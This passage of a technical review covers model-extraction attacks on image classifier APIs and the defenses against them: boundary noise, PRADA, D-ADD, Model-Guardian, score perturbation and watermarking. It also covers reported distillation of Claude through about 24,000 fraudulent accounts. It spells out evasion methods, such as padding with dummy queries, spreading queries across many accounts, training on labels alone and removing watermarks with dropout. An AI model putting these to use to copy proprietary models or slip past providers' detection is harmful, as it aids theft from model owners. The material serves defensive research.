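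*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first attack that in theory recovers an equivalent network from class labels alone. Its computation grows exponentially with the size of the network, and it was demonstrated on networks with at most four neurons in up to two hidden layers. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reduced the growth in both queries and computing time to polynomial. Its attack recovered nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers.

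That network is almost twice the size of the digit network in *PRADA*, but a ResNet-34 has about 21 million parameters and a more complicated structure. Exact recovery therefore does not yet threaten the image classifiers that companies typically sell. An attacker who only wants correct labels on photographs would also not need an exact copy.

### Randomising labels near the boundary

Many label-only attacks search for the decision boundary, so a provider could give unreliable answers near it and exact answers everywhere else. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *BDPL* (boundary differentially private layer). Differential privacy adds randomness to an answer to limit how much it can reveal.

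The provider of a two-class model chooses a distance Δ and treats every input within Δ of the boundary as sensitive. Inputs outside this zone get the true label. For an input inside it, the layer returns the true label with probability

p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and the opposite label otherwise. A smaller ε means more randomness. The guarantee concerns any two inputs in the zone. Suppose that the attacker initially thinks it equally likely that their true labels are the same or different. After seeing both returned labels, the attacker can favor one possibility over the other by odds of at most e^ε to 1.

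| ε | True label returned | Odds after two answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 98% | 20 to 1 |

Binary search fails quickly at ε = 0.1, where 39% of the answers in the zone are wrong. Zheng and colleagues intended the defense to stop attackers from locating the boundary more precisely than Δ, no matter how many queries they send.

The limit on two answers does not apply to many, though. If the provider draws new randomness each time, majority voting still works, and at ε = 0.1 about 50 repetitions give the true label with 95% confidence. If the provider always gives the same answer to the same input, the attacker can use neighboring inputs instead. Suppose the zone covers an interval of a single feature, and the attacker divides it into ten strips and sends 50 different inputs to each. The majority label will be right in nearly every strip,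 so 500 queries locate the boundary to within about a tenth of the zone. Binary search on exact labels would need about four queries, so the defense makes the search take more than a hundred times as many queries but does not stop it.

Boundary noise would hardly affect attackers who never search for the boundary. If the zone contained 2% of all possible inputs, an attacker who sent random inputs would receive wrong labels for about 0.8% of them at ε = 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues found that random inputs worked about as well as boundary searches for copying small neural networks, so the noise would probably give those models little protection.

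As with adaptive misinformation, honest customers get unreliable answers in doubtful cases. At ε = 0.1, a lender whose applicant falls just inside the approval boundary would get the wrong decision 39% of the time. The provider also has to work out whether each input lies in the zone. For a linear classifier, this takes a single calculation of the distance to the boundary, |w·x + β|/‖w‖. A deep network has no such formula, so the provider has to estimate the distance, for example by testing whether small changes to the input alter the label, which adds computation to every query.

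## Can a copier's queries be told from a customer's?

A monitor can protect a model only if a copier's queries differ measurably from an ordinary customer's. PRADA, which checks whether the distances between the images one customer submits follow a bell curve, caught most of the attacks its designers tried, but none of those attacks was made to evade detection.

### What it costs to hide from PRADA

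Juuti and colleagues also estimated how many extra queries an attacker would need to avoid detection. They assumed the attacker knew the whole detection algorithm, including the threshold δ that a provider would keep secret. This attacker adds dummy queries, which don't help train the copy and serve only to bring the distances back to a bell curve.

| Victim | Attack | Useful queries | Dummy queries needed |
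|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Jacobian-based | 1,600 | 14,274 |
| Digits | Random-class | 1,600 | 4,764 |
| Digits | Line search | 10,000 | 79,980 |
| Traffic signs | Jacobian-based | 6,680 | 41,160 |
| Traffic signs | Random-class | 6,680 | 19,986 |
| Traffic signs | Colour | 6,680 | 39,972 |
| Traffic signs | Line search | 10,000 | 99,990 |

To evade the PRADA detector, an attacker needs three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. Juuti and colleagues counted this as a drawback for attackers, who want to send few queries, partly to limit their fees. They considered the figures a lower bound because they had chosen suitable distances between queries on paper, without making images that produced them. When they tried to make such images from random noise or noisy photographs, none of their simple methods fooled the detector. The most careful method stalled after about 50 images, when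 it had to search thousands of candidates to find the next one.

The fees alone would deter few copiers. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, padding raises the cost of the Jacobian-based attack on digits from $0.16 to $1.59. If the same ratio held for 102,400 useful queries, the fee would rise from about $10 to about $101. The difficulty of making the images is a better defense, but not against copiers who use ordinary photographs, which already have the distances that the padding is meant to imitate.

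### Natural and synthetic images that PRADA misses

PRADA compares each image only with the same customer's earlier images, not with the victim's training data, so it cannot detect that a customer of a bird classifier is sending pictures of furniture. Its statistic W measures the shape of the distribution of distances between images and ignores their size, so furniture pictures can pass as easily as bird photographs even if they differ from one another twice as much. Fixed-step attacks leave a spike in the distances, but pictures drawn from one natural collection vary in much the same way as a customer's.

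*D-ADD* tested this by copying a digit classifier with pictures of clothing and a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs from CIFAR-100. W was slightly lower for the copier than for honest customers, but the difference was too small to be much use. Mixing in 10% to 30% of images from the victim's own distribution hardly changed the shape. PRADA did better when a copier sent indoor scenes to a flower classifier, so copiers can be detected when they use some natural image collections.

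Synthetic images can also go undetected. Yuan and colleagues, whose attack starts from random noise, ran PRADA on 300,000 of the images they used to copy a digit classifier, and it flagged none. The images came from the first five of 200 rounds, when they were probably still close to noise. PRADA's designers had counted random noise as honest use, a tolerance that covert learning also exploits. The images' closeness to noise is a likelier explanation than the one Yuan and colleagues gave, that the distances between the images were too small for PRADA to detect. PRADA looks for a misshapen distribution of distances, so small distances alone would not hide an attack.

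This test covered only about 0.25% of the 120 million queries that the full attack needs. Yuan and colleagues also objected that PRADA was too slow, since it took 33 hours to check the 300,000 images. At that rate, checking the whole attack would take a year and a half. If the provider checked each query before answering it, the delay would slow the copier too. A simple limit on the number of queries would also catch anyone who sent 120 million images of digits from a single account.

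In *Model-Guardian*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested PRADA against seven attacks that use generated images. With batches of 50 queries, it detected none of the attacks and raised no false alarms. That result isn't very informative, because PRADA as published starts testing only after it has recorded more than 100 distances. With batches of 500, it flagged between 13% and 32% of the attack batches, depending on the attack, and 34% of the batches from honest customers. A provider that acted on these alarms would have blocked honest customers at least as often as copiers.

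### Testing whether the images are familiar

A provider can instead check whether a customer's images resemble the victim model's training data. Adaptive misinformation does this for each query by checking the model's confidence, and the same check can be used to flag suspicious queries. *D-ADD* compared such a confidence test with PRADA and its own detector. For each detector, the researchers set the threshold so that 95% of honest queries passed, then measured how many of the copier's queries also passed. A detector that could not distinguish the two would pass about 95% of the copier's queries.

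| Victim | Honest images | Copier's images | Confidence test | PRADA | D-ADD's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Same collection | Clothing | 5% | 96% | 0% |
| Clothing | Same collection | Digits | 91% | 95% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same collection | CIFAR-100 | 34% | 96% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Same collection | CIFAR-10 | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| Flowers | Same collection | Indoor scenes | 51% | 18% | 0% |
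| Digits | US Postal Service digits | Clothing | 57% | 100% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 58% | 49% | 6% |

The confidence test works well when a digit classifier receives pictures of clothing, but fails almost completely when a clothing classifier receives digits, because that classifier is often confident about them too. The test also depends on which images honest customers send. When they sent digits from the US Postal Service instead of the collection the model was trained on, the share of the copier's queries that passed rose from 5% to 57%. Juuti and colleagues had earlier made a similar objection to detectors of adversarial examples, which may raise many false alarms when honest customers' images differ from the training data.

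D-ADD's detector judges a short run of recent queries from each account, usually the last 16 or 32 images. It uses the victim's internal features, the list of numbers that the network computes for an image before choosing a class. For each class in the run, it compares the features with those of the training images in that class:

d = ‖μᵣ − μₐ‖² + tr[Σᵣ + Σₐ − 2(ΣᵣΣₐ)^½]

Here μᵣ and Σᵣ are the mean and covariance (the spread) of the training images' features, μₐ and Σₐ are those of the account's images, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The account's score is the average of d over the classes, weighted by how many of its images fall in each.

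With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 across the training photographs of cats. An honest customer's cat pictures, with a mean of 10.5 and the same standard deviation, score 0.25. A copier's assorted pictures that the model labels "cat", with a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 3, score 10. One picture at 13 would prove nothing, since about one in 15 real cat photographs has a value of 13 or more, but many pictures averaging 13 are suspicious.

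Before this comparison, the detector shifts each image's features towards the average of the classes the model predicts for it. Familiar objects in unfamiliar settings then look less suspicious, while the features of images unlike any class hardly change. For the CIFAR-100 model, this cut the share of the copier's queries that got past the detector from more than 30% to less than 5%.

D-ADD returns a random label when the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers tested it on copiers who used one account and the same architecture as the victim. The Knockoff Nets copy of the CIFAR-10 model fell from 87% accuracy to 12%. The copy made with the label-only attack of Sanyal and colleagues fell from 89% to 10%, the same as random guessing. The victim models lost at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on images from their own collections. Customers with less typical images would probably get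 more random answers.

### When the copier has realistic images

A test for unfamiliar images is useful only if the copier lacks familiar ones. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) doubted that real copiers would lack them. The group, which included the entire *PRADA* team, confirmed the results of Knockoff Nets on complex image models but found limits to the attack. They concluded that a more realistic adversary could still copy such models and evade the known defenses.

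*D-ADD* defends the assumption by arguing that a copier with enough images like the victim's training data could train a comparable model by other means and has no need to steal one. But a copier with plenty of unlabeled images, such as a hospital with scans, may still find it far cheaper to get labels from the API than to pay people for them. Its queries look ordinary because the images are ordinary.

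The paper also tests how much such images help an attacker who knows about the defense. The attacker had a small number of realistic images and spread them evenly among many unrelated ones, hoping that whole runs of queries would get past the defense. The table gives the accuracy of the copies.

| Victim | Realistic images | Copy from these alone | Mixed with unrelated images, no defense | Mixed, with D-ADD |
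|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 600 | 92% | 99% | 11% |
| Clothing | 600 | 74% | 81% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 70% | 89% | 27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 33% | 62% | 14% |
| Flowers | 500 | 52% | 86% | 12% |

Without a defense, the unrelated images improved every copy. With D-ADD, they made every copy worse than one trained on the realistic images alone, so the researchers concluded that the defense resists this attack. But the copier can leave out the unrelated images. Because D-ADD is designed to answer realistic queries correctly, this copier would be limited only to roughly the accuracy in the third column. That limit matters for CIFAR-100 but offers little protection for digits, where 600 images produce a copy with 92% accuracy.

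### Looking for generated images

Copiers with no suitable photographs can generate images instead. Image generators enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full picture, which leaves faint regular patterns that researchers already use to detect fake photographs. Model-Guardian, a defense by Yang and colleagues, checks queries for these patterns. It turns each query into a map of how strongly each pixel affects the output of a separate, pre-trained network, which removes most of the picture's content. The map then goes to three classifiers, one trained on images from a model-stealing attack and the others on images from two general kinds of image generator. If any of the three classifies the image as fake, the detector flags the query.

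The detector recognised 95% of the images from the seven attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of real ones. When the researchers trained the classifiers directly on the images, the figures were 73% and 8%. The detector also worked on images from 13 general-purpose generators, most of which it had not been trained on. Converting a 256-by-256-pixel image took 0.08 seconds.

The provider flattens the scores it returns for a flagged query but keeps the classes in the same order. Once a customer has sent 50,000 queries, the provider ends that customer's service if more than half of them were flagged. On CIFAR-10, attackers with a budget of 20 million queries made copies with 11% to 15% accuracy, compared with 35% to 94% without the defense.

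Most of this protection came from cutting off accounts. When the researchers retested five of the attacks with detection and the cut-off but no flattening, the copies reached 14% to 19%. With flattening alone, four of the five reached 53% or more. Ending an account at 50,000 queries leaves the copier with 0.25% of the planned budget, which is too little for attacks that generate their own images. Honest customers who send photographs should rarely be cut off, because at a false-alarm rate of 4% they would have about 2,000 of their 50,000 queries flagged, far below the limit of 25,000.

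Yang and colleagues assumed in their tests that honest customers send real images. A stock-photo site that sorts its pictures with an image classifier may now receive many generated ones, and would then look like a copier. The detector would also miss a copier who sends natural photographs, as in Knockoff Nets. Yang and colleagues suggest using a different kind of detector for such attacks, but they tested only generated images. They also did not test the attack by Yuan and colleagues. The better version of that attack alters the pixels of a noisy image directly, so it may not leave a generator's patterns.

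### Copying through many accounts

All these detectors analyze each account separately. PRADA detected nothing when Schwarzer and colleagues spread an attack over 400 accounts, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Model-Guardian cannot resist copiers who work together. They point out that extra accounts cost money and that flagged queries would still get flattened scores. But 20 million queries split into batches of 50,000 need only 400 accounts, and flattened scores do not hide the top label.

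Copying is harder when the detector needs fewer queries from each account. D-ADD needs only 16 or 32 to recognise unfamiliar images, and it fills each new account's record with training images so that it can start at once. *D-ADD* estimates that a copier would need thousands of accounts, based on a figure of 6 million queries for Knockoff Nets. The paper's own Knockoff Nets attacks used 60,000 or fewer, but even 50,000 queries would take 3,125 accounts if each could send 16 images before the detector reacted. The paper adds that providers commonly limit how many accounts one person can open.

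The need for thousands of accounts may deter an individual, but a company can obtain them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude language models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to improve their own models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, a number a developer could easily reach while testing an application. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had responded publicly when it went to press.

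AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* lists more than 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's campaign, more than 3.4 million in Moonshot's and more than 150,000 in DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek's campaign made up about 1% of the total.

A provider could pool its customers' queries, as the extraction monitor does, but picking out 24,000 accounts among a million customers would take the monitor's greedy method about 24 billion checks. Pooling also cannot distinguish colluding users from a large group of unrelated ones. In the experiments by Kesarwani and colleagues, the joint extraction status rose with the size of the group even when the users sent random queries, and it would presumably rise for a large group of honest customers too.

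A provider needs other evidence to link accounts. Anthropic described clusters of fraudulent accounts that sent their traffic through commercial proxy services, which resell access and hide where requests come from. The requests concentrated on the abilities that most distinguish Claude, including coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Thousands of accounts switching models together suggests a common operator.

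Anthropic's response includes classifiers that look for copiers' queries, behavioral fingerprints, stricter checks on new accounts and information sharing with other AI companies. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. Providers can report only the campaigns they find, so these accounts do not show how many copiers went unnoticed.

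## Can an attacker undo altered scores, and what do customers pay?

A provider that cannot link a copier's accounts can still alter the scores that every account receives. A copier who suspects this can use only the top label, try to work out the original scores, or look for inputs whose scores the defense leaves unaltered.

### Keeping only the top label

If a defense never changes the top label, an attacker can ignore the scores and train on the labels, as with an API that returns only labels. When Lee and colleagues tested this against reverse sigmoid on CIFAR-10, the copy's agreement with the victim rose from 40% to 78%, close to the 82% of a copy trained on the true scores. Kariyappa and Qureshi also found that reverse sigmoid gave only slightly more protection than no defense when the attacker used only the labels.

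Prediction poisoning and adaptive misinformation can change the top label, so a copier who keeps only labels still collects some wrong ones. *Black-Box Dissector* tested how well this protects a CIFAR-10 victim model against copiers who sent it 30,000 ImageNet photographs. One of the attacks, ActiveThief, chooses its photographs by active learning. One version picks photographs that differ from each other, and the other picks those the copy is least certain about. The table shows the accuracy of the victim and of each copy. The strength listed is the confidence threshold for adaptive misinformation and the distance limit for prediction poisoning.

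| Defense and strength | Victim | Knockoff Nets | ActiveThief, varied | ActiveThief, uncertain | Dissector | Dissector, no self-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.56% | 74.44% | 74.24% | 74.21% | 80.47% | 79.02% |
| Misinformation, 0.5 | 91.23% | 74.13% | 69.14% | 71.61% | 79.95% | 78.66% |
| Misinformation, 0.7 | 89.10% | 73.61% | 59.78% | 64.84% | 78.25% | 73.61% |
| Misinformation, 0.9 | 85.14% | 54.98% | 50.19% | 51.07% | 74.40% | 61.81% |
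| Poisoning, 0.5 | 91.56% | 71.83% | 73.75% | 72.07% | 80.01% | 78.87% |
| Poisoning, 0.8 | 89.45% | 58.01% | 60.89% | 65.83% | 79.23% | 76.49% |

The two defenses measure strength on different scales, but they can be compared by how much accuracy customers lose. Misinformation at 0.7 lowered the victim's accuracy by 2.5 points, and poisoning at 0.8 lowered it by 2.1. At these settings, both defenses lowered the accuracy of the ActiveThief copies by between 8 and 14 points, but that of the Dissector copy by only 2.2 and 1.2 points. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, propose a break-even point for such comparisons, at which the copy loses one point for each point the victim loses. A defense at that point is no better than deploying a worse model. Against the Dissector attack, both defenses fell short of it. Even misinformation at 0.9 lowered the victim's accuracy by 6.4 points and the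 copy's by 6.1.

Much of the copier's resistance came from self-teaching, in which the copy trains on its own predictions. Without it, misinformation at 0.9 lowered the copy's accuracy by 17 points instead of 6. The wrong labels act like noise in the training data, and self-teaching keeps the copy from memorising them. A defender who tests only against copiers whose models memorise wrong labels will overestimate the protection.

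The Knockoff Nets column is harder to interpret because it suggests that poisoning at 0.8 was far more effective than misinformation at 0.7, which the ActiveThief columns do not support. Its 73.61% figure also appears for a different attack in the same row, so one of the two may be a misprint. The test covers only CIFAR-10, where these defenses also did poorly in other comparisons, so it does not show that they would fail as badly on a bird classifier.

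Kariyappa and Qureshi tested label-only training against both prediction poisoning and adaptive misinformation. It produced worse copies than training on the altered scores when the attacker used Knockoff Nets, but sometimes produced better ones with Jacobian-based queries, depending on the strength of the defense.

### Recovering the original scores

Labels carry less information than scores, so an attacker might prefer to undo the distortion rather than rely on labels. Lee and colleagues tested three attacks on reverse sigmoid, again on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker knew about the defense.

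| Attack on the protected model | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|
| Add the same formula to the surrogate | 10% |
| Train with squared error instead of cross-entropy | 18% |
| Train a network to undo the distortion | 22% |
| Ignore the defense and train on the altered scores | 40% |
| Keep only the top labels | 78% |

In the first attack, the copier puts the reverse sigmoid on top of the surrogate and trains the combination to reproduce the altered scores. If this worked, the surrogate underneath would match the victim. But different true scores can give the same altered score, and training can settle on the wrong one. Suppose the victim's true score for a class is 0.01 and the surrogate's is 0.25. With the settings from the earlier example (β = 1 and γ = 0.5), these become 0.42 and 0.38 before rescaling. Training raises the surrogate's score to close the gap and stops near 0.33, which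 also becomes 0.42 but is further from the victim's 0.01 than the surrogate's original score was.

The second attack replaces the cross-entropy loss, which reverse sigmoid was designed to inflate, but still trains the copy on altered scores. For the third attack, the researchers trained a small network on 16,670 pairs of original and altered scores. The network recovered some of the lost information, though less for the answers that the defense had changed most, and it did not improve the copy.

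All three attacks did worse than the ordinary attack, which ignores the defense. Knowing about a defense cannot leave an attacker worse off, because the ordinary attack is still available. The results therefore show only that the three attacks tested failed.

A better attack could use what copiers know about classifiers in general. In the earlier example, true scores of 0.99, 0.01 and 0 became 0.39, 0.28 and 0.33, but true scores of about 0.67, 0.33 and 0 would produce the same answer. A copier who guessed the first set would usually be right, because well-trained classifiers tend to give one class a score close to 1. In tests by Ullah and Khojasteh, the median top score of a CIFAR-10 model was above 0.99999. But when a model is this confident, its recovered scores give the copier little more information than its label.

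Ullah and Khojasteh also write that fixed formulas such as reverse sigmoid are vulnerable to D-DAE, a 2023 attack that learns to recover the original scores. A fixed formula makes this easier because an attacker who knows it can apply it to their own model to produce as many training pairs as they need. Newer defenses that alter scores include ModelGuard (2024), which draws on information theory, but according to Ullah and Khojasteh it also makes the protected model somewhat less useful.

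Prediction poisoning has no fixed formula, because the changes depend on a stand-in network that the attacker cannot see, but the changes do have a regular structure. In the earlier example, the defense changed scores of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.59, 0.11 and 0.30 by mixing in extra probability for "fox". "Cat" remained just over five times as likely as "dog". An attacker who correctly guessed which class the defense had raised could therefore recover the ratios among the others.

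### Looking for inputs that get true answers

Adaptive misinformation gives mostly true answers to an attacker whose inputs resemble the victim's training data. An attacker without such inputs can send assorted photographs and keep only the confident answers. If one photograph in five passed the confidence threshold, the attacker would need 250,000 queries to get 50,000 true answers. At Amazon's old price, that would cost $25 instead of $5.

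Kariyappa and Qureshi anticipated this attack. They argued that the copier would need many more queries, and that the provider could block anyone who sent many unfamiliar inputs. They also suggested that the provider could make the two kinds of answer look alike by smoothing the victim's scores or sharpening those of the misinformation model. They did not test these measures.

Each measure would also affect honest customers. With sharper misinformation, a customer who submits an unusual photograph gets a wrong answer with high confidence. Smoother scores understate the victim model's confidence, even in answers it scores as nearly certain, and they may also help the copier. Ullah and Khojasteh found that softening a CIFAR-100 model's scores, with no other defense, made the copy 4.7 points more accurate. The softer scores revealed more about which classes the model treats as similar. On CIFAR-10,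 softening did not help the copier.

### Gradient redirection

Prediction poisoning is slow, and its shortcut finds only approximate solutions. Mazeika and colleagues replaced it with gradient redirection, which chooses a direction z and alters the scores to push the copier's step that way as strongly as possible. With G again holding one direction per class, the provider maximises

(Gᵀỹ) · z = Σₖ ỹₖ vₖ, where v = Gz

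while keeping ỹ a valid set of probabilities within a distance ε of the true scores. The number vₖ measures how far extra probability on class k pushes the copier towards z. The best solution adds ε/2 to the class with the highest value and takes the same amount from the others, starting with the lowest value. (If the top-valued class reaches a probability of 1 first, the process stops there.) The researchers proved that no other set of scores within the limit does better.

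In the earlier example, the arrows for "cat", "dog" and "fox" were (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the true step was (1.40, 0.10). If z points directly against the true step, the values are −2.8 for "cat", 1.3 for "dog" and 1.5 for "fox". With a distance limit of 0.5, the provider moves 0.25 from "cat" to "fox".

| Method | Returned scores (cat, dog, fox) | Copier's step | Progress in the true direction |
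|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | (1.40, 0.10) | 100% |
| Prediction poisoning | 0.59, 0.11, 0.30 | (0.77, −0.19) | 54% |
| Gradient redirection | 0.55, 0.15, 0.30 | (0.65, −0.15) | 45% |

Prediction poisoning takes probability from every other class in proportion, including "dog", even though the probability on "dog" was already training the copier in the wrong direction. Gradient redirection takes all of it from "cat" and leaves "dog" unchanged.

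The new method is also faster because it needs only the list v, not all of G. To get v, the provider computes the copier's step for the current scores, multiplies it by z to get a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to the scores.

Mazeika and colleagues also used the same z, a list of ones, for every query so that the pushes add up. Pushing against each true step separately can fail, because pushes on different photographs may cancel out. They also trained the stand-in network on the copier's own queries for ten passes, which worked better than leaving it untrained. Orekondy and colleagues had found the opposite, possibly because they trained their stand-ins on the victim's data.

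The second change needs the copier's queries to train the stand-in, and the experiments assumed that these queries arrived in one batch. A real API must answer queries as they come and usually does not know which ones belong to a copier.

The table gives the copy's error rate when each defense could lower the victim's accuracy by one point.

| Victim | Copier's photographs | No defense | Prediction poisoning | Gradient redirection |
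|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unrelated | 10.2% | 15.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 9.0% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unrelated | 44.5% | 52.2% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 35.5% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Birds | Unrelated | 41.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% |
| Birds | Similar | 40.3% | 49.6% | 54.1% |

Gradient redirection did better in every row, by 0.4 to 4.5 points. But when the sacrifice on CIFAR-10 rose to five points, prediction poisoning did better against a copier who sent unrelated photographs, 25.9% to 22.4%. No defense did much when the scores had to stay close to the truth. With an average distance of at most 0.1, none of the five defenses the researchers compared raised the error of a CIFAR-10 copy by even one point when the copier sent unrelated photographs.

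The paper tested only one defense-aware attack, which trained copies on labels alone. The tests used the two CIFAR datasets with unrelated photographs. In most settings, these copies had higher error rates than copies trained on the altered scores, but their accuracy fell less as the provider increased the distortion.

### A guaranteed top label

Antidistillation sampling was originally a defense for language models. Ullah and Khojasteh adapted it to image classifiers and added a guarantee that the top label never changes. The provider first trains a small stand-in student and measures how far its answers are from the victim's on a set of held-out images. It then makes two frozen copies of the student, one with its parameters shifted slightly in the direction that increases this gap, and one shifted the other way. For each query and each class k, it compares the two:

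Δₖ = (ln p₊(k) − ln p₋(k)) / (2ε)

where p₊ is the output of the worse student, p₋ is that of the better one, and ε is now the size of the shift. A positive Δₖ means that belief in class k goes with being a worse student. The provider adds λΔₖ to the logarithm of each of the victim's scores, where λ is the strength of the defense, and rescales the results into probabilities.

Without a limit, this hurts customers more than the copier. At a strength of 0.5 on CIFAR-100, it took 12.2 points from the victim and 5.9 from the copy. ADS-C therefore computes the largest safe strength for each input. If t is the top class, each rival j allows a strength of at most

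(ln(yₜ/yⱼ) − m) / (Δⱼ − Δₜ)

The rule applies only to classes that gain on the top class when the scores are distorted. A margin m of 0.05 keeps the top class slightly ahead. The provider uses the smallest of these limits, or λ if that is lower, and leaves the scores unchanged if the result is negative.

Suppose that λ is 3 and that Δ is 0 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 4 for "fox".

| Photograph | True scores (cat, dog, fox) | Strength used | Returned scores |
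|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 | 1.31 | 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 |
| Doubtful | 0.51, 0.47, 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 |

The label is "cat" both times. The doubtful answer is almost unchanged, while the clear one now looks doubtful.

The copier in the experiments had the victim's own training images, without their labels, so a test for unfamiliar inputs would not have caught it. At a strength of 3, the victims' accuracy did not change, but the copy's accuracy fell from 47.3% to 30.0% on CIFAR-100, from 81.4% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 47.8% to 34.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes.

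A copier who used only the labels reached 47.0% on CIFAR-100 and 81.6% on CIFAR-10, as good as copying the undefended scores. The victim models were so confident that their scores added almost nothing to their labels. ADS-C therefore gave no protection against a copier who ignored the scores. Ullah and Khojasteh accept this, arguing that any accurate API reveals its labels. Repeating a query does not help a copier, because the same input always gets the same answer.

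The experiments did not include a copier who estimates the distortion and subtracts it, which was left to future work. The copier would have to reconstruct a direction that the provider keeps secret. But the defense works because the provider's stand-in model resembles the copier's model, and the two had the same architecture in every experiment. A copier could train a similar stand-in and perhaps use it to estimate the distortion.

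The researchers also relaxed the guarantee by lifting the limit for one input in ten. On CIFAR-100, this lowered accuracy for customers by 6.4 points and reduced the label-only copy's accuracy from 47.0% to 38.5%. On CIFAR-10, customers lost 7.9 points, nearly as much as the copy, which lost about 8.5.

### What honest customers lose

The table compares the costs to customers. The times come from Mazeika and colleagues, for models with 10 to 200 classes.

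| Defense | Wrong labels | Scores | Extra time or computing | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | None | Not available | None | Customers who need scores |
| Reverse sigmoid | 2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, none on five other datasets | Nearly flat when the model is confident | Almost none | Customers who need scores |
| Prediction poisoning | Up to a limit the provider sets | Altered for everyone | 0.15 to 2.66 seconds per query | Everyone |
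| Gradient redirection | Up to a limit the provider sets | Altered for everyone | 0.04 to 0.42 seconds per query | Everyone |
| Adaptive misinformation | 0.3 to 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 | True above the threshold, false below it | Less than double the computation | Customers with hard or unusual inputs |
| ADS-C | None | Confident answers look doubtful | Two passes through small networks | Customers who need scores |

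The drop in accuracy can understate how many labels a defense changes. In experiments by Lee and colleagues on CIFAR-10, reverse sigmoid changed the top label for 15% of test images, but accuracy fell by only two points because some of the changed labels were already wrong.

Ullah and Khojasteh describe the cost of ADS-C as exactly zero, but this holds only for customers who use just the label. At a strength of 3, the version without a limit lowered the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy from 71% to 7%, so it must have changed at least nine in ten of the correct labels. For each of those inputs, ADS-C stops just before the label changes and returns a near tie, with the right class only about 5% ahead of the next one, so customers can no longer tell a confident answer from a doubtful one.

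The shop with a fraud threshold of 0.04 could receive a score of 0.49 for an order whose true probability of fraud is 0.01, and would end up checking almost every order. Someone copying the model can discard the altered scores and train on the labels, but the shop has no substitute for accurate scores. The researchers acknowledge that this harms customers who rely on the full set of scores.

For the 200-class bird model, prediction poisoning added 2.66 seconds to each query and gradient redirection added 0.42 seconds. A customer who sent 50,000 photographs one after another would wait about 37 extra hours with prediction poisoning and about 6 with gradient redirection.

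Customers with unusual inputs are the hardest to protect, because researchers usually measure a victim's accuracy on test images from the same collection as its training data, so the published figures mostly leave these customers out. *D-ADD* points out that some legitimate queries differ more from the training data than attack queries do. A clinic with an older scanner might send only such images. Adaptive misinformation could give it wrong answers to many of its queries, while customers with typical scans noticed nothing. If customers like this sent a tenth of all queries and bore the whole of a 6.4-point loss in overall accuracy, their own accuracy would fall by 64 points.

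The distance between true and returned scores has a different flaw. Mazeika and colleagues averaged it over the copier's queries rather than those of honest customers. Adaptive misinformation mainly alters answers to unfamiliar inputs, so this average makes it look more harmful to typical customers than it is. The clinic's scans may look as unfamiliar as a copier's photographs, however, so for the clinic this average could be the more realistic figure.

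## Does a watermark survive extraction, and does it prove theft?

DAWN harms honest customers far less than altering scores does, because it falsifies fewer than one answer in 200 and leaves the rest unchanged. But it does not make copying harder. It protects a model only if the copy still reproduces the false labels when the owner finds it and a judge accepts them as proof of theft.

### Training a copy that does not memorise

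In the test with 250 triggers, dropout kept a small CIFAR-10 network from memorizing most of DAWN's false labels. Szyller and colleagues also tried weight decay and other networks, in tests that favored the copier by giving it correct labels for the rest of the victim's training set. The table shows runs in which these methods removed most of the watermark. Each row gives results for the copy at its most accurate point in training.

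| Copy | Method | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with the method | False labels repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | Dropout | 79% | 77% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | Weight decay | 79% | 72% | 32% |
| Traffic signs, small network | Weight decay | 89% | 71% | 17% |
| Objects (Caltech256) | Dropout, on a different network | 73% | 59% | 36% |
| Digits | Dropout | 97% | 53% | 9% |

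The researchers wrote that, apart from the digit model, these copies stayed about as accurate as unmarked ones. That is true of the small CIFAR-10 network with dropout, but the traffic-sign copy lost 18 points of accuracy. Neither method removed the mark from the large CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, probably because those networks have far more capacity than the task needs.

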